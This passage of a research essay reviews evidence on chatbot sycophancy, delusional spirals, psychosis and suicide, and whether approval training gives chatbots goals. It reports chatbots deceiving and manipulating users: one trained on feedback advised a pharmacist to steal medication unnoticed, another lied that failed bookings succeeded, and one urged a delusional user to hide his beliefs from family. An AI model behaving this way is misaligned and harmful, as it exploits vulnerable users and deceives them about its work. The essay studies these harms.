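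Over shorter periods, companions can help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students given a companion designed to support well-being improved in mood and general well-being relative to students who did not get one. Another study found that texting a fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. These results are compatible with the year-long survey, because a companion could relieve loneliness in the short term and still take the place of a friend over time.

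### Patients with psychosis

Experiments to test whether chatbots cause delusions would be unethical, so the evidence comes from observation. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes.

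Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 more had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Of the 28 whose chatbot use appeared harmful, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable when psychosis is just beginning. Clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life when an illness is new, and so record chatbot use more often.

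The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and that it seemed to have set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only 3. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. These findings fit the view that chatbots mainly worsen an existing or emerging illness. Prior illness doesn't rule out harm from a chatbot, because the chatbot can turn an illness that a patient might have managed into one that puts them in hospital.

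The timing of the cases gives some support to the idea that GPT-4o's sycophancy was partly to blame. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI launched that model in May 2024, a period that makes up only a little over half of the time covered. But chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem both grew over those years, so clinicians would probably have recorded more cases later in the period whatever the model was like.

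The 28 patients make up 0.013% of those in the search, which Bergson and colleagues say converges with OpenAI's estimates. The resemblance means little because the two counts measured different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt team's count covered more than three years and included only patients whose clinicians had recorded that a chatbot played a harmful role.

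The Danish search of psychiatric notes that identified 38 patients with possible harm has similar limits. Aarhus University's *New research* acknowledges that the search does not document a direct causal link. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases, and 6 cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in reports, but that many more cases went undetected. The same notes described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or ease loneliness.

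Clinicians who examine individual patients also tend to describe the chatbot as one influence among several. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes the chatbot as a factor that interacted with others and affected the patient's behavior and response to treatment, rather than as the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing evidence of this kind can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

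Chat logs come closer to showing how chatbots might contribute to harm. Mehta and colleagues analysed the logs of 19 users and found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages. The chatbots' messages were longer, which left more room for an endorsement, but the chatbots were still endorsing delusions, not just failing to object to them.

### Suicide, and the people chatbots may have helped

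Suicide is even harder to study because it is rare in any group small enough for researchers to follow closely. At the worldwide rate, only about one in 150 trials the size of the OpenAI–MIT one would include a suicide. A trial would need roughly 15 million people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 9 to 10 deaths per 100,000 a year. Only the largest chatbot companies have records on that scale, and those records would have to be linked to data on deaths.

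Researchers can instead survey users about their exposure to dangerous messages. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarizes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The figures are alarming even if some respondents misread or misremembered a reply, but they do not show how many of the teenagers acted on the encouragement, or how many would have hurt themselves anyway.

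Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported on 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and about 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These students were still using the product, and nobody knows whether the thoughts would have passed without it. The same uncertainty applies when a bereaved family believes a chatbot caused a death, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony and dismiss the other. Chatbots could also prevent some suicides and contribute to others, so the total number of suicides could barely change even if both effects were real.

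### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strong where researchers could assign people to different chatbots, but weak where they had to rely on case histories. Each of the two comparisons is graded below.

| Harm | Compared with no chatbot | Compared with a less agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs and attitudes | Limited, since the main experiments gave everyone advice | Strong for immediate effects, unknown for lasting ones |
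| Dependence and loneliness | Moderate for a small effect on loneliness | Moderate for wanting to return, weak for lasting dependence |
| Delusions | Suggestive for making them worse, weak for starting them | Weak, though the chat logs make an effect plausible |
| Suicide | Very weak in both directions | Very weak |

The evidence on delusions gets a higher grade than the evidence on suicide because several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Clinicians describe chatbots amplifying symptoms, chat logs show chatbots endorsing delusions, and experiments show that approval makes people surer of themselves. For suicide, the evidence linking chatbots to actual deaths consists mostly of individual cases. A low grade means that the size of the effect is unknown. With hundreds of millions of users, it could be zero or thousands of deaths a year, and the studies so far could not detect the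 difference.

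## Can mere agreement lead a rational person astray?

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, so some have used mathematics to ask whether agreement alone could lead a careful reasoner to a false belief. If it could mislead only gullible or ill people, cases like those of Torres and Brooks would be mostly explained by something about the users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models a user who reasons perfectly and a chatbot that tends to validate her. In its simulations, she still sometimes becomes almost certain of something false.

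### How the model works

The user wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The paper writes H=1 for the true statement and H=0 for the false one. She begins with 50% confidence in each and has a conversation of 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
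2. The chatbot draws two facts about the question, like two of the day's headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

If the chatbot replies impartially, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. If it replies sycophantically, it gives whichever report would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true. Suppose she says that the flu shot worries her, and the two facts are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either, while a sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction or invents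 a study that did find a link.

The parameter π is the share of the chatbot's replies that are sycophantic rather than impartial. In the basic version, the user is "naïve", meaning she assumes every reply is impartial. Chandra and colleagues call a delusional spiral catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% confident in the false statement.

### Why twelve facts are enough

The following arithmetic is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's settings and shows how a spiral starts. The odds, meaning the probability of the false statement divided by the probability of the true one, start at 1. A fact that points towards the falsehood has a 3/5 chance of turning up if the false statement is right and a 2/5 chance if it is wrong, so hearing one multiplies the odds by 1.5. A fact that points towards the truth divides them by 1.5. The user is 99% confident in the falsehood when the odds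 reach 99. Since 1.5^11 is about 86 and 1.5^12 is about 130, she passes that level once she has heard twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones.

An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact only 40% of the time, so it rarely builds up a surplus of twelve misleading facts. Another chatbot never invents anything but always reports the more validating of its two facts. When the user voices the false belief, this chatbot reports a misleading fact unless both facts point towards the truth, a chance of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. When she voices the true belief, it reports a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, a chance of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

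If *b* is her current confidence in the falsehood, the overall chance that the next fact misleads her is 0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*), or 0.16 + 0.48*b*. At 50% confidence the chance is 40%, so the flattering chatbot is at first no worse than the impartial one. The chance exceeds one half once *b* exceeds about 71%, and from then on the evidence tends to strengthen her false belief instead of weakening it. A surplus of three misleading facts, which could arise by bad luck, raises her confidence to 77%. With an impartial chatbot she would probably recover over the next few dozen rounds, but with the flattering one her confidence in the falsehood tends to keep rising.

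The same feedback helps a user who leans toward the truth early on, because a sycophantic chatbot then tells her misleading facts less often than an impartial one would. Sycophancy therefore drives users' beliefs apart. In the sample conversations that Chandra and colleagues plot, users split into two groups, one that quickly learns the truth and one that quickly becomes sure of the falsehood.

The tipping point also depends on π, the share of replies that are sycophantic. For the truthful chatbot, it rises to about 92% when π is one half, and there is no tipping point when π is below about 42%. A chatbot that can invent facts is more dangerous, because its tipping point when π is one half is 60%, which the user reaches after a single misleading fact.

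### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With a chatbot that could invent facts, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even at π=0.1. At π=1, half of the conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral, because every reply repeated the user's opinion to her as evidence and she became certain of a belief that was as likely to be false as true. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts lowered the risk, but spirals still became more common as π rose, and the increase was again significant from π=0.1.

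To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, they also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. The table shows how a naïve user fares over 100 rounds with a chatbot that follows a single rule throughout. The last figure comes from the paper, and the others were calculated from its settings.

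| What the chatbot reports | Chance of a catastrophic spiral |
|---|---|
| One of its two facts, chosen at random | About 0.7% |
| Whichever of its two facts better supports the user's opinion | About 15% |
| A claim made up at random | About 23% |
| Whatever claim best supports the user's opinion, true or not | 50% |

Just choosing which true facts to show the user thus raises the risk about twentyfold. The third row shows that flattery is not the only cause of harm. A chatbot that in effect answers at random misleads nearly a quarter of naïve users, because they treat its noise as evidence. When every reply may be invented, flattery roughly doubles the risk that misplaced trust has already created.

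### Does it help to warn the user?

The researchers also simulated an "informed" user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her estimate of π along with her belief about the question. On average, she learns roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is. If it is sycophantic nearly all the time, she stops trusting it and her belief stays near 50%, so she avoids the falsehood but learns nothing about the question.

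Her risk was much lower than the naïve user's at every value of π. With a chatbot that could invent facts, it was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Her risk declined from π=0.6 upwards, where constant agreement reveals the chatbot's bias. With a truthful chatbot, her risk was above the impartial baseline from π=0.2 upwards, and it misled her more often than the chatbot that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among real facts is harder for her to detect statistically.

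They compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can get a judge to convict more often even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is apt, but the effect on the informed user is small because probability theory limits it. If a Bayesian reasoner starts at 50% and correctly understands how her source picks its reports, her chance of ever becoming 99% confident in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The informed user understands her source correctly except that she is uncertain about π, so the limit applies to her average risk across the values of π she considers possible. Her risk can be higher for some of those values.

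The naïve user reasons faultlessly, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot's agreement is independent evidence, and with the worst chatbot she goes wrong half the time. So agreement can badly mislead a rational person who makes this mistake, but it seldom misleads one who allows for it correctly. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases are sometimes small, but they argue that small rates matter when there are so many users, and quote Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

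Real users probably fall between the two types. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them, but kept talking to it. In studies the paper cites, some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted the flattery or even liked it. One said the chatbot was manipulating you, "just not in a bad way".

### A test with real people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics. If a chatbot draws its examples from whatever the user already believes, a large group of Bayesian users will on average get no closer to the truth, while each becomes surer of her own guess. The same happens in the simulations at π=1, where users start with no leaning either way and end up certain but evenly divided.

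The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and is then shown 8-10-12 learns very little, because the sequence fits both the guess and the real rule.

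| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Show sequences that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot's ordinary behaviour was statistically equivalent to deliberately confirming people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants enthusiastically but not which sequences to show. People in that group found the rule 11.8% of the time, so praise probably did less damage than the choice of examples. This supports the finding that carefully selected truths can mislead. However, the puzzle was abstract and participants had nothing at stake. People who saw random sequences were also much more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating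 than those who saw confirming ones (16.1% against 1.8%). GPT-5.1 may also have treated each guess as a request for examples that fit it, in which case it was following instructions too literally rather than flattering anyone.

### How realistic is the model?

The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the result. Simulations show that a mechanism could work, but they do not show that it caused any actual delusion. The article itself says it is still unknown how often such spirals happen to real people.

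Nobody knows the true value of π. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on SycEval, a 2025 test of how often models change their answers to medical and mathematical questions when a user objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* gives SycEval's overall rate as 58.2%, but models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The overall rate also includes changes from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, leaves these out of its own measure because they are not clearly errors. If π were about 15%, neither kind of sycophantic chatbot would have a tipping point, although the simulations suggest that some extra spirals would still occur.

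An average could also hide large differences. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least sycophantic of the current models it compared, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about ones at work. A single conversation can also be far more sycophantic than a test average, as the one with Brooks was.

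The model also reduces belief to a single yes-or-no question and makes the chatbot the user's only source of information, whereas real people have friends, doctors and search engines. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) allows for outside evidence. In its equations, a user's opinion tends to return to a stable state. The force against this tendency is the strength with which the chatbot echoes her multiplied by her fondness for flattery. When that force passes a threshold, an undecided user drifts to one extreme or the other and stays there. Because the two are multiplied, a user who is indifferent to flattery escapes the trap even if her chatbot is very sycophantic. Strong, authentic evidence can also bring a trapped user back, but this is harder if the chatbot selects real evidence to suit her, because the evidence then becomes part of the feedback.

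*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), by the same three researchers, simulates a social network whose members are influenced by both their chatbots and their neighbours. Without intervention, the network remains deluded, but a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth can pull the average opinion out of the delusion. This result is encouraging, but it is partly built into the equations, which make the teachers move steadily towards the truth regardless of what everyone else thinks. Neither paper tests its equations on real users. The cases suggest that outside evidence works unevenly, since Brooks dismissed his brother's warning but gave up his theory after Gemini's second assessment. A chatbot that tells a user to cut off family and friends, as Torres's did, brings the user closer to the isolated situation in the simulations.

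The simulated chatbot is also milder than a real one because its earlier replies don't affect its later ones. If the user expresses doubt about the falsehood, a sycophantic reply immediately supports her doubt. In the real conversations that Mehta and colleagues analysed, a chatbot's delusional message lost half its influence on the chatbot's own later messages after about 2.5 of the chatbot's turns, but lost half its influence on the user in less than one of the user's turns. A chatbot that stays consistent in this way may argue against a user's doubts instead of supporting them, as ChatGPT did when Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional.

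Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The naïve user does not set that limit, because a person who reasons less perfectly but distrusts chatbots would do better. Even the informed user is ideal only in that she makes the best use of her evidence. Somebody who refused on principle to be 99% sure of anything a chatbot said would never have a catastrophic spiral, but would sometimes doubt things that are true.

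### A chatbot that favours neither belief

Chandra and colleagues point out that the simulated chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either statement. The prosecutor in the economic example, by contrast, wants a conviction. The chatbot validates what the user says in one round and will validate the opposite in the next if she changes her mind. A user can therefore become 99% sure of a falsehood even though nothing in the system was aimed at that belief.

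The chatbot still has a preference. Goal-directedness, as Bengio and his co-authors define it, can concern any outcome in a system's environment, which for a chatbot includes the user's state of mind. The sycophantic rule selects the report that will raise her confidence the most. This preference covers only one round at a time and only the opinion she has just voiced. If the rule instead maximized validation over the whole conversation, the best strategy would be to make her certain of one view early, whether true or false, because she would then be highly confident in almost everything she said afterward.

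The simulations cannot show whether such a preference is necessary. Each report supports one side or the other, so a chatbot that simply matched its report to the user's last opinion, without estimating how she would react, would mislead her just as often. Both chatbots' replies depend partly on what the user has said she believes, unlike the answers of Bengio's cat-and-dog sorter, which depend only on the evidence.

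Removing that dependence helps but is not enough. The chatbot that makes up claims at random favours no outcome, yet it still misleads about 23% of naïve users. The risk falls below 1% only when the chatbot also reports real facts without selecting among them, so it matters whether a system such as Scientist AI would choose which facts to report.

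## Does training on users' approval give a chatbot a goal?

The simulated chatbot flattered its user because researchers had written a rule that made it do so. Developers don't write such a rule for real chatbots, but they do train them on people's approval. Researchers disagree about whether the result of this training should be called a goal.

Training on users' approval can produce what looks like a goal. It reinforces compliments and other details that happen to please people, such as a warm opening or a closing question that invites another message, until the chatbot behaves as if it were trying to keep people happy and talking. No engineer asked for this, and the model needn't form any plan when it writes, because all the selection happened during training.

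### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues deliberately trained models to win users' approval, about five months before OpenAI released the ChatGPT update trained on thumbs-up ratings. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is tiny by current standards and had already gone through safety training.

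Other AI models simulated the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and a copy of Llama usually took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits the feedback that companies collect because it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, while RLHF usually requires comparing two replies to the same message.

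The chatbot practised four tasks. It had a tool only in the booking task, and in the others it could only talk.

| Task | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket, room or table | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the plan |
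| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. The same training also made Gemma-2 models much more harmful, including one with 27 billion adjustable settings, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

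### How training singled out a minority

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling, so the researchers repeated the therapy task with a mixed population. Most users were independent-minded and rated bad advice poorly, but a minority were gullible or over-dependent and liked it. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, similar to what ChatGPT's memory feature supplies. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

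For illustration, suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouragement raises their ratings from 5 to 9 but lowers everyone else's from 7 to 2. Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 5, a drop of about 4.8 points, so training would eliminate the behaviour. Encouraging only the gullible users would raise the average by 0.08 points. A company watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the rise, but training on ratings would still favour this selective encouragement.

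To test what the chatbot was responding to, Williams and colleagues ran a variation in which they replaced the descriptions of gullibility with a favourite colour, red or blue. Only users who liked red rewarded bad advice. The chatbot learned to target them with it faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful.

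In another variation, the two groups of users had identical profiles, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who would reward it and in 20% of conversations with the rest. These results suggest that the chatbot learned whichever cue went with approval and was not targeting weakness as such. In the main experiment, that cue happened to be vulnerability.

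### Remedies that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because no single sentence is false.

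Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after the harmful training, and when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot's scores matched the original model's. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, but these could therefore miss a fault that affects only a few users unless they include conversations with similar users.

Williams and colleagues let the chatbot write private reasoning before replying, to see how it might justify its advice. It almost always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, and it often proposed deceiving people for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. This reasoning may not show what the chatbot intended, because the training had not involved written reasoning and other studies have found that a model's stated reasons can differ from whatever produced its answer. Williams and colleagues do not draw a firm conclusion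 from it.

The training also rewarded results only one or two turns ahead. When the researchers tried rewarding results over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly. They showed that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it can produce a chatbot that cultivates someone's dependence over months. Some of the set-up was artificial too, since the booking tool always failed and risky choices always turned out well. The researchers argue that the problem could arise even if only a small share of real users gave such feedback.

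### Warmth without a reward for approval

Flattery can also come from training that uses no ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

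The warm models gave wrong answers more often on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

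Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not explain the errors. The warm models generally kept their knowledge and mathematical skill, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. Instructing a model to be warm without retraining it also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

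This is probably because people who comfort somebody tend to avoid contradicting them, and a model that imitates comforting language learns to do the same. If so, a chatbot can validate a sad person's mistake without any tendency to seek approval. But the experiment does not rule out approval training as a contributing cause. Developers had already trained all five models to be assistants, and Ibrahim and colleagues think that human raters may have taught such models to favor warmth over accuracy, a pattern that the new training then amplified.

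### What newer models show

Much of the basic evidence on sycophancy comes from models that companies have long since replaced. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces this evidence to work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in five assistants. Later tests measure how quickly a model gives in to repeated pressure, or how much it flatters a user's self-image.

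Current models still flatter people, though less often and mainly on certain subjects. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of these conversations contained sycophancy, but the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic then used new training data for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the results suggest that targeted training can reduce sycophancy.

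Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compared how six models responded when the wording of a question leaned one way or the other. Telling the models to avoid sycophancy helped moderately and sometimes made it worse. Having them consider what they would answer if the question had assumed the opposite reduced sycophancy to nearly zero, and they still responded to evidence. That matters because, as *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns, a model trained to hold its ground may also ignore good reasons to change its answer. The success of such a simple exercise suggests that much of this sycophancy is a bias in how models process a question, not a fixed aim of pleasing the person who asked it.

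### Harm as a small case of misalignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute see the chatbot harms as an early case of misalignment, in which an AI pursues something other than what people intended. They argue this in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument depends on the gap between what chatbots say about such harm and what they do, not on how many people chatbots harmed or whether those people were already ill.

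Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man named John who agrees that flattering someone on the verge of psychosis is dangerous, but then tells friends in that condition that they are geniuses. They say that nobody should give John great power, whatever his reasons and however kindly he treats everyone else. In an interview with The Guardian, Soares applied the same reasoning to Adam Raine's death, calling the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if such systems became smarter.

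They see in ChatGPT a set of "local behaviors" that push people towards psychosis even when lasting harm is likely, but they do not claim that it had a long-term plan. They note that if it had wanted as many deluded users as possible, it could have persuaded a wealthy user to pay vulnerable people to chat with it, but it didn't.

They also point out that the flattery continued for months after OpenAI tried to stop it. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had commercial reasons not to try as hard as it could. The newsletter jasmi.news argues that sycophancy is an alignment problem "but not at the model level", since OpenAI could make GPT-4o less obsequious and eventually did. On that view, the conflict was between safety and the company's product goals. Yudkowsky himself made a similar point in a New York Times interview quoted by Longreads (2025), saying that to a corporation,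 a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user".

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the trouble to a general rule that "you don't get what you train for". The experiment by Williams and colleagues fits that rule poorly, because the chatbot they trained to get high ratings did get them. *Healthy AI Relationships as a Microcosm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that human feedback "totally worked" on the real chatbots, and that the harm came from pushing a roughly correct measure too far. If so, the failure lies in the choice of reward, which is still misalignment but easier to understand than an alien drive.

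Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that companies would reduce the flattery with patches while its underlying cause remained, so falling rates of sycophancy don't refute their view. But they also expect other symptoms to appear when one is suppressed. Anthropic's reduction in sycophancy spread from relationship advice to other subjects, which is mild evidence against that expectation, though it involved only one symptom.

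### Harm as role-play

Another explanation is that the chatbot has no goal of its own and is continuing a conversation in character. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a model trained to predict text has to represent the people in it. In one example, Linda wants a colleague to recommend her for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself. To continue the story well, a model must track what both of them want, but it does not need to want the job.

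In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found traces of such characters in the internal activity of three models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average pattern of activity in its network during each one. The patterns differed most between roles that resemble a helpful assistant and fantastical roles. The researchers used this difference to measure, turn by turn, how far a model had moved from its usual character.

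The models stayed close to the assistant pattern when users asked coding questions or made practical requests, but moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own nature. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues limited the network's activity so that it could not move too far from the assistant pattern. This made harmful replies less common without reducing the models' abilities.

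When Lu and colleagues pushed a model far from its assistant persona, it often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. They did not test ChatGPT, but its talk of "Breakers" and pierced veils sounds much the same. Drift would also explain the inconsistency that troubles Yudkowsky and Soares. A model answers a direct question about psychosis as an assistant, but hours into a conversation about destiny it may be playing a prophet. A commenter under the LessWrong post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* noticed that GPT-4o "does not seem agnostic" about which delusions it reinforces. Drift towards mystical characters would explain this selectivity, but simple mirroring of users would not.

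Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They made two models less sycophantic by shifting the models' internal activity towards sceptical or critical characters, using patterns that other work had derived from role-play rather than from examples of flattery.

But a role that a chatbot plays can include aims. 404 Media reports on a study in which a chatbot warned a simulated delusional user not to tell his family about his beliefs. The chatbot wrote that they might try to medicate him, and said, "It would threaten us." It could have been writing as a character in a science fiction story or protecting its hold on the user, and we can't tell which from the message alone.

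### Observations that could settle it

Treating vulnerable users differently doesn't show that a chatbot has a goal, because a chatbot that seeks approval and one that has merely learned a consoling style should both do it. Training on approval can teach a chatbot to single out people who reward flattery, but sad messages also make warm models less accurate and draw models away from the assistant role. A better test would separate vulnerability from approval by using simulated users who are distressed but plainly dislike flattery. A chatbot that seeks approval should stop flattering them once they object, while one with only a learned style should continue.

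Researchers could also check whether a chatbot steers a user over many turns. A chatbot with a lasting goal might disagree with the user early on to earn trust that it could use later, or switch tactics when one failed. In the booking task, the chatbot switched from lying to dissuasion only because the researchers had changed the training. A chatbot would have to make such a switch during a conversation, with its settings fixed, for researchers to conclude that the goal was its own.

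*CogManip* (2026) gave two models explicit goals, such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned to emotional tactics that weakened users' resistance, while GPT-5.4's behavior hardly changed. Testers could check whether a chatbot behaves as DeepSeek did even without being given such goals. They would also need to measure tactics and effects separately, because a chatbot may try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds by other means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately in experiments with people in the US, the UK and India.

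A recent lawsuit contains the kind of evidence that would suggest a chatbot has a goal. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT led him to believe he was Jesus and then to attempt suicide. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that, according to the logs, ChatGPT persisted when he said he worried he was delusional. When he logged back in days after nearly dying, it allegedly tried to draw him back into the delusion. A chatbot with the goal of keeping its user might do this, but so might one that still had the earlier conversation, or a stored memory of it, and continued in the same role.

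Removing that history would help to distinguish a role from a preference acquired in training. A role depends on the text that established it, whereas a trained preference is stored in the network's settings and should reappear in a new conversation. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained had such a preference, since they encouraged gullible users from the first reply. The evidence from the delusional spirals points more towards a role. Gemini dismissed Allan Brooks's theory when he described it neutrally in a new chat, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that journalists later found Gemini could also slip into feeding a delusion. Approval training may still have made chatbots more likely to adopt that role, by rewarding the agreeable replies that begin such conversations.

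## Were these systems without agency?

Bengio and his co-authors judge agency by three pillars: goals, affordances and intelligence. All three come in degrees. People used these chatbots at different times, so it matters what each product could do at the time.

### Which tools the chatbots had

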